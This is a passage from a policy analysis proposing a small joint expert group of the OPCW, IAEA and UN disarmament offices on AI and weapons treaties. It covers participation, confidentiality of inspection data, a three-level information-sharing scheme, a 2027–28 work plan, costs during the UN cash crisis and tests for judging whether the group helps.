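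The usual way to include countries that are not members of a treaty is to give them observer status. BWC review conferences already let countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty join the discussion without taking part in decisions. But observers need the members' permission, as Russia's objection at the CCW conference showed.

The group could also hold separate sessions. Everyone could attend a session on what tests of AI models have found, and only CWC parties would stay for one on chemical declarations. The chemicals treaties run their joint conferences in much this way. Separate sessions would also make it easier to keep information confidential, because OPCW rules treat giving information to a non-party government as a release outside the organisation.

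The best protection is to limit the group to giving advice, so that only a treaty's own parties could turn that advice into a rule. Advice still has some influence, especially on small delegations that lack the time to write an alternative, so the group should leave each treaty's parties to draft any text that would apply only to them.

The objection would mostly disappear if members served as individual experts, although nationality can still matter. Members of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board must be citizens of a CWC party, so an Israeli or Egyptian chemist cannot join. A joint panel wouldn't need that restriction, since its members would see no inspection data.

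The group also needs a rule for parties that have lost some of their rights. CWC parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and in October 2026 the British government welcomed the restoration of Syria's rights and privileges (FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). If a joint group had existed during the suspension, someone would have had to decide whether Syria could vote in it. The simplest rule would apply a suspension under one treaty only to the sessions on that treaty.

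### Companies and scientists

AI companies can see what their users ask, test models with the safety filters off, and learn what a new model can do months before the public does. University scientists know which steps of an experiment usually go wrong. Few foreign ministries have either kind of knowledge, and treaty staff have only some of it.

The OPCW included people from AI companies in its study of AI. It lists one member from Google DeepMind and one from Chemical.AI, which sells software for planning chemical synthesis. The chair, Müller-Buschbaum, works for the consultancy Accenture. IBM, NVIDIA, Google DeepMind, Chemical.AI and the IAEA also sent speakers. The OPCW lists nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta as a member or invited speaker, so apart from Google DeepMind the group heard mainly from specialists. A joint group on general-purpose models would need to include more of the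 companies that build them.

The IAEA has relied more on short events. In January 2025 it brought 30 outside experts to Vienna for three days, some of them from private companies, and governments' support programmes attended as observers (IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025)). It also has an arrangement with Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up that will use IAEA data to refine its AI models. This covers unclassified information, such as the agency's publications, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atomic Canyon inks AI deal with IAEA*.

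Companies have a smaller role in the CCW's GGE. The Red Cross and campaign groups attend as observers, but company engineers usually speak only as part of a national delegation or at the chair's invitation. The UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026 let companies participate fully, probably because no negotiations were taking place.

One objection to including companies is that they would help judge their own products. A Chemical.AI employee belonged to the OPCW group, which made a fairly mild recommendation about such vendors. There is no sign of improper influence, but supporters of stricter controls could reasonably ask whether a group without vendors would have gone further. A large developer might also use its seat to argue for rules that hurt smaller rivals, for instance rules on models that anyone can download.

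Excluding companies would leave the group dependent on whatever those companies choose to publish. Other members have interests too. The OPCW's experts included a professor at South Korea's military academy and an Austrian army colonel, and government scientists may be as reluctant to embarrass their employers as company scientists are.

The World Health Organization's cancer research agency has a workable compromise for specialists who have a conflict of interest but know something important. When it assesses whether a substance causes cancer, it may invite them to answer questions and contribute to the discussion, but they cannot chair the meeting, draft text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation.

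A joint group could treat AI developers the same way. Their employees would present test results and explain how their filters work, then leave before the others wrote the conclusions. The group should ask several competing companies for the same evidence and, where possible, have a public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute check it. The group would lose some good members under this rule. A strict version might have prevented Müller-Buschbaum from chairing the OPCW's study, depending on what Accenture sells.

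Companies can also influence a group through the software it uses. The OPCW's experts used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to combine members' contributions into draft text, and an image generator to make first versions of the illustrations. They disclosed this in an annex and kept people responsible for reviewing the results. This was sensible for a public report, but a group with access to confidential files could not put those files into a commercial chatbot.

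### What inspectors may not pass on

Governments let OPCW inspectors into factories on the understanding that trade and military secrets will stay secret. The CWC's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* treats information as confidential if the country it concerns says so, or if the OPCW's director-general thinks disclosing it could cause damage. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and their duty not to disclose what they learned continues after that. The OPCW must tell a country at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there.

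The detailed policy, OPCW (2017), has three levels of secrecy: restricted, protected and highly protected. The highest can cover samples, site photographs, diagrams of a production process and lists of a factory's customers. People may see such material only if they need it for a particular task, regardless of seniority.

The OPCW counts giving confidential information to another international organisation as a release, even if the public never sees it. Unless the country concerned consents, the OPCW's Executive Council or annual conference has to approve the release, and the recipient must need the information for its own role in carrying out the CWC. A joint group on AI would struggle to show that it had such a role. The director-general must also be satisfied that the recipient can protect classified material, and must agree with the recipient on how to handle the files. Even after a document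 is declassified, the OPCW needs a separate approval to release it.

The IAEA's rules are tighter still. Under the standard safeguards agreement for NPT parties without nuclear weapons (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies), the agency may not communicate what it learns to "any State, organization or person". It may still give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for safeguards. It may also publish summaries about nuclear material if the board and the countries directly concerned agree. A country can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive designs on its premises, so that the documents never go to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

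Some governments already accuse the IAEA of carelessness with confidential information. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna wrote to the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, about protecting such information and asked the agency to publish an explanatory note. If a joint group leaked inspection data, Iran would have a much stronger argument for telling inspectors less.

The BWC has no comparable system because it has no inspectors. Negotiators drafted confidentiality rules for a proposed inspection protocol. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) examined the protocol a year before the United States rejected it. Officials in the support unit follow the UN's general rules on sensitive documents, but those rules were not written for chemical inspection data.

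These restrictions harm a joint group less than they may seem to, because most evidence on AI misuse comes from published research and companies. The group could write a note on new models and automated laboratories without inspection files. The restrictions matter more when the OPCW and the IAEA want to build software together. Under the OPCW's policy, "information" covers anything that can reveal data directly or indirectly, in any form. A machine-learning model trained on confidential photographs would probably count, because such models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

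The two agencies could still exchange made-up test images, computer code and methods for finding errors. Each agency would have to train its own model on its own files, so the saving would be modest. Experts at the IAEA's 2025 workshop suggested experimenting with artificial training data while checking how well the resulting software works on real cases.

### What nuclear-armed states keep to themselves

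The nuclear-armed states have never given an international body the most sensitive facts about their nuclear command and control. An enemy who knew which sensors and software fed a warning system might be able to deceive or disable it. A government therefore has a security reason to refuse questions, even if it has nothing embarrassing to hide.

Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, describes discussions of AI at NPT meetings as vague and expects resistance to more sensitive subjects such as nuclear command. Alvira suggests focusing first on less political technical uses, such as helping IAEA inspectors. This is a good way to start a conversation among NPT parties, but it would probably not lead to one about warning systems, because a government that trusts the IAEA's image software still has strong reasons to keep the software in its own warning systems secret.

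A joint group could work with material that is already public. In November 1979, for example, data from a training exercise got into American warning computers, which then showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radar and found no attack. Specialists could discuss how modern software might have handled that alarm without revealing how any current system works. Nuclear-armed states could also say which kinds of decisions they would never use AI for, although nobody else could check what they said.

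### Assessments that could teach a misuser

A risk assessment can be dangerous even if all its sources are public. The OPCW's experts recommended that the organisation use AI to look for unknown chemicals related to existing chemical weapons, and for ways of making such weapons from ingredients that the CWC does not list. The results would help inspectors find gaps in the control lists, but they would also help someone planning a chemical attack choose which ingredients to buy.

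A list of warning signs has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The experts published general examples, such as anonymous access to a chemistry platform for sensitive questions, and readers learn little from these. If a list also gave the number or type of queries that would trigger an alert, a careful user could avoid triggering one.

The CWC's confidentiality rules were written mainly to protect governments and companies from each other, but the director-general can also classify information whose disclosure would damage the mechanisms for implementing the convention. That power could cover a list of blind spots, but it would not settle which governments should see the list. The British government told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia had repeatedly used Novichok nerve agents, so a list sent to all 193 parties would reach a government that some of them consider likely to use chemical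 weapons.

### A scheme with three levels

The group could sort its information by who may see it, and let the people who supply sensitive material decide how far it travels.

| Level | Who may see it | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Everyone | Average results of trials with novices; general warning signs; methods for testing inspection software | The group, after a specialist in each field has checked the text for hazards |
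| Share between secretariats | Named officials who need it, under a written agreement | Exact alert thresholds; invented images for testing software; companies' anonymised accounts of misuse | Whoever supplied it |
| Keep at home | Only the agency, company or government that holds it | Inspection files and models trained on them; designs for toxic chemicals; users' names; details of nuclear command | The holder, who may offer a general conclusion |

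A dispute over dangerous research suggests that the middle level would matter most. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave out details of experiments that had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets. Vaccine researchers and health officials in other countries might have needed those details, but no system existed for sending them to selected people. Partly for that reason, a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication, and both papers came out later that year. A joint group should therefore settle its agreement on sharing before it receives anything hazardous.

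The scheme handles the case of a suspicious chatbot user reasonably well. The company would keep the user's name or give it to the national police, the secretariats would receive an anonymised description of what the person tried, and the public would learn the general warning sign. This depends on the company being willing to report the case and on someone removing enough detail to keep the description anonymous, which is hard when only a few laboratories do a particular kind of work.

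Deciding what to share about unlisted ingredients for chemical weapons is harder. The OPCW would keep the synthesis methods to itself, but customs services would need the chemicals' names to stop suspicious shipments. The OPCW could put those names among many others on a watch list, without explaining why each was there. Some information would still leak, and inspectors would have to weigh that against the chance of catching a shipment.

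A published paper on a toxin and a published test of a laboratory robot may each be harmless, but a note explaining how they fit together may be dangerous. A joint group exists to combine such facts, so the specialists who check its texts should read each new one alongside those it has already published. They should also come from different fields, because a chemist may not notice what a microbiologist would find alarming.

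The group is probably more likely to keep too much secret than too little, because officials may lose their jobs for publishing something dangerous but are unlikely to be blamed for withholding something useful. The group should publish by default and require anyone who objects to name a specific harm. It should also review restricted material every year, because new models may make some of it common knowledge. The holder would still make the final decision on sharing anything in the bottom row of the table, because the OPCW and the IAEA could not join otherwise.

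## Planning the work, paying for it and testing whether it helps

A group that works from published research and companies' voluntary accounts can start without access to inspectors' files. The plan below is hypothetical, and no government or organisation has proposed it. The group takes the simplest form that could still produce something. It consists of staff from the OPCW, the IAEA and UNODA, one full-time coordinator and ten outside experts. UNODA's delegation includes officials from the BWC and CCW support units, and governments have no seats. The group covers the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons and the agencies' own use of AI in inspections. It does not cover autonomous weapons or nuclear command.

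### A work plan for 2027 and 2028

| Period | Work | Product |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2027 | The Secretary-General and the heads of the OPCW and the IAEA exchange letters; UNODA finds a coordinator | A two-page mandate that expires on 31 December 2028 |
| April–June 2027 | Staff open a register of AI developments and a glossary; the experts start a joint review of one case | First quarterly note |
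| July–September 2027 | The experts finish the review | A report of at most 10,000 words |
| October–December 2027 | Staff present the report to CWC, BWC and CCW parties | Governments' reactions, on the record |
| January–June 2028 | The experts choose a second case; staff write a short paper on inspection software for NPT parties | Revised register and glossary |
| July–December 2028 | Staff present the second report; an outside evaluator examines the group | A decision to renew the group or let it end |

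Each entry in the register would record what an AI system did, who tested it and how, which treaties it concerns, and when staff should check the entry again. The entry for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues might read "153 novices, no significant benefit, models from mid-2025, concerns the BWC, check when someone repeats the trial." Without the models' date, a diplomat who finds that result in 2028 could easily assume it describes current models.

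Staff could base the glossary on the 12-page one in the OPCW's AI study and leave out words that CCW negotiators are still arguing about.

The joint review would also use an invented case, in which a customer in one country asks a general-purpose AI model how to alter a known toxin, then orders the work from a cloud laboratory in another. Both the CWC and the BWC apply, and the experts could discuss the case without accusing anyone or needing secret files. They would work out who could have noticed each step, which records an investigator would want, and what advice governments could give laboratories. They would not name the toxin or describe the alteration.

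Six months is short for this work. The OPCW group had a year, in which it held three full meetings, video calls every two weeks from March to November, and a drafting session in December. But it covered six technical areas, from planning chemical synthesis to training inspectors, while the joint experts would cover one case. The BWC's next review conference will probably be the last until about 2032, so a better report in early 2028 would reach the parties after they had settled their programme for the years ahead.

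The 10,000-word limit is partly to help readers and partly because the UN is short of money. UNODA (2025) notified governments that the Secretariat's economy measures required all reports to be shorter.

### How a finding would reach a decision

Suppose the experts conclude that cloud laboratories should verify who orders work on toxins and keep the records for ten years. Under the CWC, the finding would go through six steps.

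1. The experts agree on the wording, and specialists check it for hazards. One expert could hold it up here unless the group publishes dissenting views.
2. The OPCW's director-general receives the finding and probably asks the Scientific Advisory Board for an opinion. The OPCW's own AI study was still at this stage in March 2026.
3. A government turns the finding into a draft decision. Staff can help with the text, but without a government behind it the finding remains a document on a website.
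4. The Executive Council discusses the draft. An opponent can ask for more consultations, and a few months' delay may mean missing that year's conference.
5. The annual conference adopts the decision, by a vote if consensus fails.
6. Each government passes the requirement on to its laboratories. A government that voted yes may still do nothing.

Most findings would probably stall at the third step, because a finding can lapse there without anyone rejecting it. The coordinator should therefore look for two or three sponsors from different regions while the experts are still writing. Even with sponsors, a decision is more likely in November 2028 than in November 2027.

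Governments can consider a report much sooner when they asked for it. The CCW's expert group adopted its report on autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026, and its chair presented the report to the review conference's preparatory committee the following week, according to a United Nations transcript. The conference opened ten weeks later. Its provisional agenda, printed in UNODA's *Final report* (2025) on the previous CCW meeting, had an item for that report but none for reports from outside bodies. A joint group's paper would have had to come up under "other matters" unless a government submitted it as its own.

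Under the BWC, a finding could reach the parties through the support unit's annual report or a government's working paper. Neither route would have worked in December 2025. Governments submitted 44 working papers to a meeting planned for three days, but the parties could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). They adopted a report and ended the meeting on the first day.

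CBW Events (2025) reports that a 20-minute break lasted 90 minutes, after which the chair's side announced that the meeting would be purely procedural. About a dozen delegations then spoke, and none openly supported Russia's position. South Africa, speaking for the African parties, warned that a lack of real discussion could reduce confidence in the treaty. The parties had not properly discussed the support unit's annual report since 2022, according to another CBW Events report (2025) from the same month.

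The BWC's prospects may improve after the Working Group's last session in December 2026. In August the support unit counted 93.5 per cent of the draft as agreed or nearly agreed, including paragraphs about which experts would sit on the science mechanism's reporting committee. If governments create the mechanism, the joint group could send its biology findings to it. But CBW Events reported that the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned delegates that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement. Richard Guthrie, who writes CBW Events, doubted that many parties would then pay for four more years of talks. If the talks fail, a government would have to bring the joint group's findings to the review conference itself.

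The NPT offers even less. Its next preparatory meeting would normally be in 2028. The meeting could discuss a paper on inspection software but would not decide anything about it. The IAEA's Board of Governors could make such decisions.

### What the plan would cost

The UN publishes cost estimates for much of what the group would need. The CCW support unit's 2025 report lists two professional posts. UNODA's *Estimated Costs Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2025) estimates the unit's staff costs for 2026 at $620,900, or about $310,000 per official.

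The nearest comparison for the cost of the experts is a study of nuclear-weapon-free zones by up to 25 specialists, which needed $440,600, including $283,000 under the UN's disarmament budget, according to UN Press' *Delegates in Fifth Committee Consider 2025 Programme Budget Implications of Draft Resolutions* (2024). Translation is expensive too. The UN's *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.43* (2024) put the cost of issuing the Secretary-General's report on military AI, estimated at 50,000 words, in six languages at $143,800, or nearly $3 a word.

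| Item | Basis for the estimate | Two-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| One full-time coordinator | Half the staff cost of the CCW's support unit | $621,000 |
| Ten experts | Two fifths of the disarmament share of the 25-expert study | $113,000 |
| Two 10,000-word reports in six languages | The rate for the report on military AI | $58,000 |
| Total | | $792,000 |

This comes to roughly $400,000 a year. The estimate for the experts is the weakest because it assumes they would travel about as much as the specialists on the other study did. The OPCW's experience would be a better guide, but its report acknowledges the donors without giving the amount they contributed.

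The total also leaves out the time of the staff who attend. If five offices each lent an official for one day a week, that would equal another full-time person, and the true cost would be closer to $1.4 million. Agencies rarely count this time, which is one reason they agree to join groups and then send whoever is available.

A group of governments would cost more. The CCW's expert group needed $325,400 for ten days of meetings in 2026, and would have needed $442,700 for 15 days or $560,000 for 20, according to UNODA's *Estimated Costs 2026 Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025). Each extra day costs about $23,500. Ten days a year of similar talks on AI would add about $650,000 over two years, not including governments' travel costs.

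The support units have no spare capacity for this. The CCW's staff, expert group, review conference and preparatory meeting came to about $1.34 million for 2026, including $99,400 for the preparatory meeting (UNODA, 2025). If CCW parties had to pay for the joint group, it would add nearly a third to that total, for work that mostly concerns other treaties. The BWC's unit had five officials and an intern at the December 2025 meeting. At the CCW's average cost per official, five officials would cost about $1.6 million a year, and a single joint coordinator would cost a fifth of that.

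### Paying for it during a cash crisis

The $400,000 is about one dollar in every 8,600 of the UN's regular budget for 2026. The Assembly adopted that budget of $3.45 billion without a vote on 30 December 2025, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. Estimates of the reduction from 2025 range from 7 per cent, in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), to 9 per cent, in a paper by the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026), a Swedish institute that follows UN finances. By October the Secretariat had cut 3,116 posts, and Guterres was proposing a further cut of 1.2 per cent for 2027, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026).

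The UN may also lack the cash to spend an approved budget. In July 2026 the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the regular budget had no cash beyond August, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The Assembly had just suspended, for four years, a rule that made the UN credit governments with unspent money it had never received. Ramanathan said the suspension would help temporarily but did not solve the underlying problem. In September the United States paid $725 million and China $641 million, which eased the shortage. Governments still owed the regular budget $1.46 billion, over 90 per cent of it from one member, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

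In these conditions a small request can fare worse than a large one, because governments expect staff to find the money themselves. In 2024 the UN General Assembly was about to create a panel of 21 scientists on the effects of nuclear war, which needed an extra $61,400 for the following year. The Assembly's Fifth Committee, which handles budgets, decided that staff should make every effort to absorb the cost. The Secretary-General had told governments that he could not identify anything to cut to pay for the report on military AI. A joint group with a UN mandate and no money of its own would probably take time from the few officials who already serve the treaties.

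The plan would do better to rely on voluntary contributions, as the OPCW's AI group did. Plausible donors include the sponsors of the military AI resolutions and Switzerland, which paid for much of the chemicals treaties' cooperation. Money from a few Western governments would give Russia a reason to say the group belongs to them. Having several donors from different regions, none paying for a particular topic, would weaken that complaint but not remove it. An agency could also lend an official as coordinator, which would cut the cash needed to about $170,000 over two years. UNIDIR might house the group but could hardly pay for it, since its board has noted reductions in its UN funding (UNIDIR, 2026).

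### The calendar and too many processes

| When | Meeting |
|---|---|
| January 2027 to September 2029 | UN experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, four sessions of two weeks |
| 2027 and 2028 | CCW expert group on autonomous weapons; the structured dialogue on military AI; the UN working group on an arms race in outer space |
| April 2027 | REAIM summit on military AI, Nairobi |
| October–November, both years | First Committee, New York |
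| November 2027 | CWC annual conference, The Hague; CCW annual meeting, Geneva |
| By the end of 2027 | BWC review conference, Geneva |
| 2028 | CWC review conference; first preparatory meeting for the NPT's 2031 review; end of the CCW group's mandate |

The Conference on Disarmament sits in Geneva for 24 weeks a year. In 2026 the CCW had 23 days of scheduled meetings and the BWC 18, so an ambassador covering both had 41 days of meetings. From 9 November to 16 December, there was a major disarmament meeting every week in Geneva, The Hague or New York.

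Some signs suggest fatigue among governments. In September 2025, the three regional groups in the CCW told the support unit that they could not find anyone to chair the parties' annual meeting. A Ugandan diplomat eventually agreed on the understanding that the meeting would be cut from three days to one. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Only 85 of the 128 parties attended. The East European group also gave up its turn to nominate the president of the 2026 review conference. Fatigue may not be the whole explanation, because the quarrel between Russia and the EU over procedure also makes chairing the body unattractive.

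Just Security warned the sponsors of the military AI resolution about "process fatigue" after a series of UN groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. It proposed consolidating the work, with one UN process on military AI as the main forum. HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, argued that coordinated forums can reinforce one another, since some are better at technical standards and others at political negotiation. Neither argument shows that adding a forum reduces the number of meetings.

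The joint group would not pay for itself by saving meetings, because it could not cancel any treaty's meetings. CCW-style talks cost $23,500 a day, so the group would have to save about 17 days of them a year to cover its own cost, and the CCW's expert group meets for only ten. The chemicals treaties cut delegates' travel by holding their conferences together, but the four weapons treaties meet in three cities and on different cycles.

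The group can avoid adding meetings for governments. Under the plan, the experts and staff meet among themselves, and governments hear from them only in existing sessions or at a lunchtime briefing beside one. A group of governments meeting for ten days a year would increase that 41-day load by about a quarter. The largest delegations would send a specialist, and many others would send no one. If governments want to discuss a report directly, the June 2026 exchanges on military AI are a better model, because nobody had to negotiate the summary.

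### Tests an outsider could apply

The evaluator should choose the tests before the work starts, and should not come from UNIDIR if UNIDIR has helped run the group. The evaluator can run three tests using only public documents.

It is easiest to check whether secretariats have stopped duplicating reviews. In early 2027 the coordinator would list, by subject, every assessment of AI that the participating organisations had published in the previous two years. At the end of 2028 the evaluator would do the same and count the subjects that two organisations had covered separately within 12 months of each other. The count should include repeated surveys of the same research but exclude a second team's attempt to check a disputed result, because independent teams may catch each other's mistakes.

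A harder test is whether treaty decisions use the group's findings. The evaluator would search the decisions of the CWC's conferences and the BWC's review conference for paragraphs that use a finding to give someone a task. Paragraphs that only "take note" of a finding would not count, and neither would anything the OPCW's experts had already recommended in 2026, since governments might have adopted it anyway. One qualifying decision by the end of 2028 would be a good result for a group this small. Governments can also act without a treaty decision, so the evaluator should check whether any have sent advice to their own cloud laboratories.

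Another measure is the time between a development and its discussion. Researchers published the experiment with the altered drug-discovery model in March 2022. The OPCW's science board held a workshop on AI that June, but the 16 recommendations came out four years after the experiment. A reasonable target would be three months from publication to an entry in the register, and a year to a discussion in a treaty meeting. The evaluator should pick the developments to time, because the group would offer the ones it handled well. It would also help to time a subject outside the group's remit, such as drones that spray chemicals, as a comparison. If the OPCW took up drones just as quickly, the group probably made no difference.

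A failing group would often still publish its reports on time. The clearest sign of failure would be two annual conferences in a row at which no government sponsored a finding. Other signs would be register entries long past their checking dates, agencies that send a different junior official each time, and a request for a bigger mandate before the first report is out.

The most harmful failure would be a government using the group as an excuse to delay other work. A delegate in The Hague might argue that CWC parties should wait for the joint experts to finish before acting on the OPCW's 16 recommendations, or BWC parties might treat the group as a substitute for their own science mechanism. CBW Events and Reaching Critical Will report on many of these meetings in enough detail for outsiders to find such arguments. One speech would be weak evidence that the group is causing delay, since a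 government that wants delay can always find a reason. If a treaty body postpones a decision to wait for the group, the heads of the agencies should announce that the group will not report on that subject.

The mandate should say that no treaty body needs to wait for the group, and it should expire unless the three heads renew it in writing. If it expires, UNIDIR's centre could take over the register and the glossary, since both use only public material and one person could keep them up to date.
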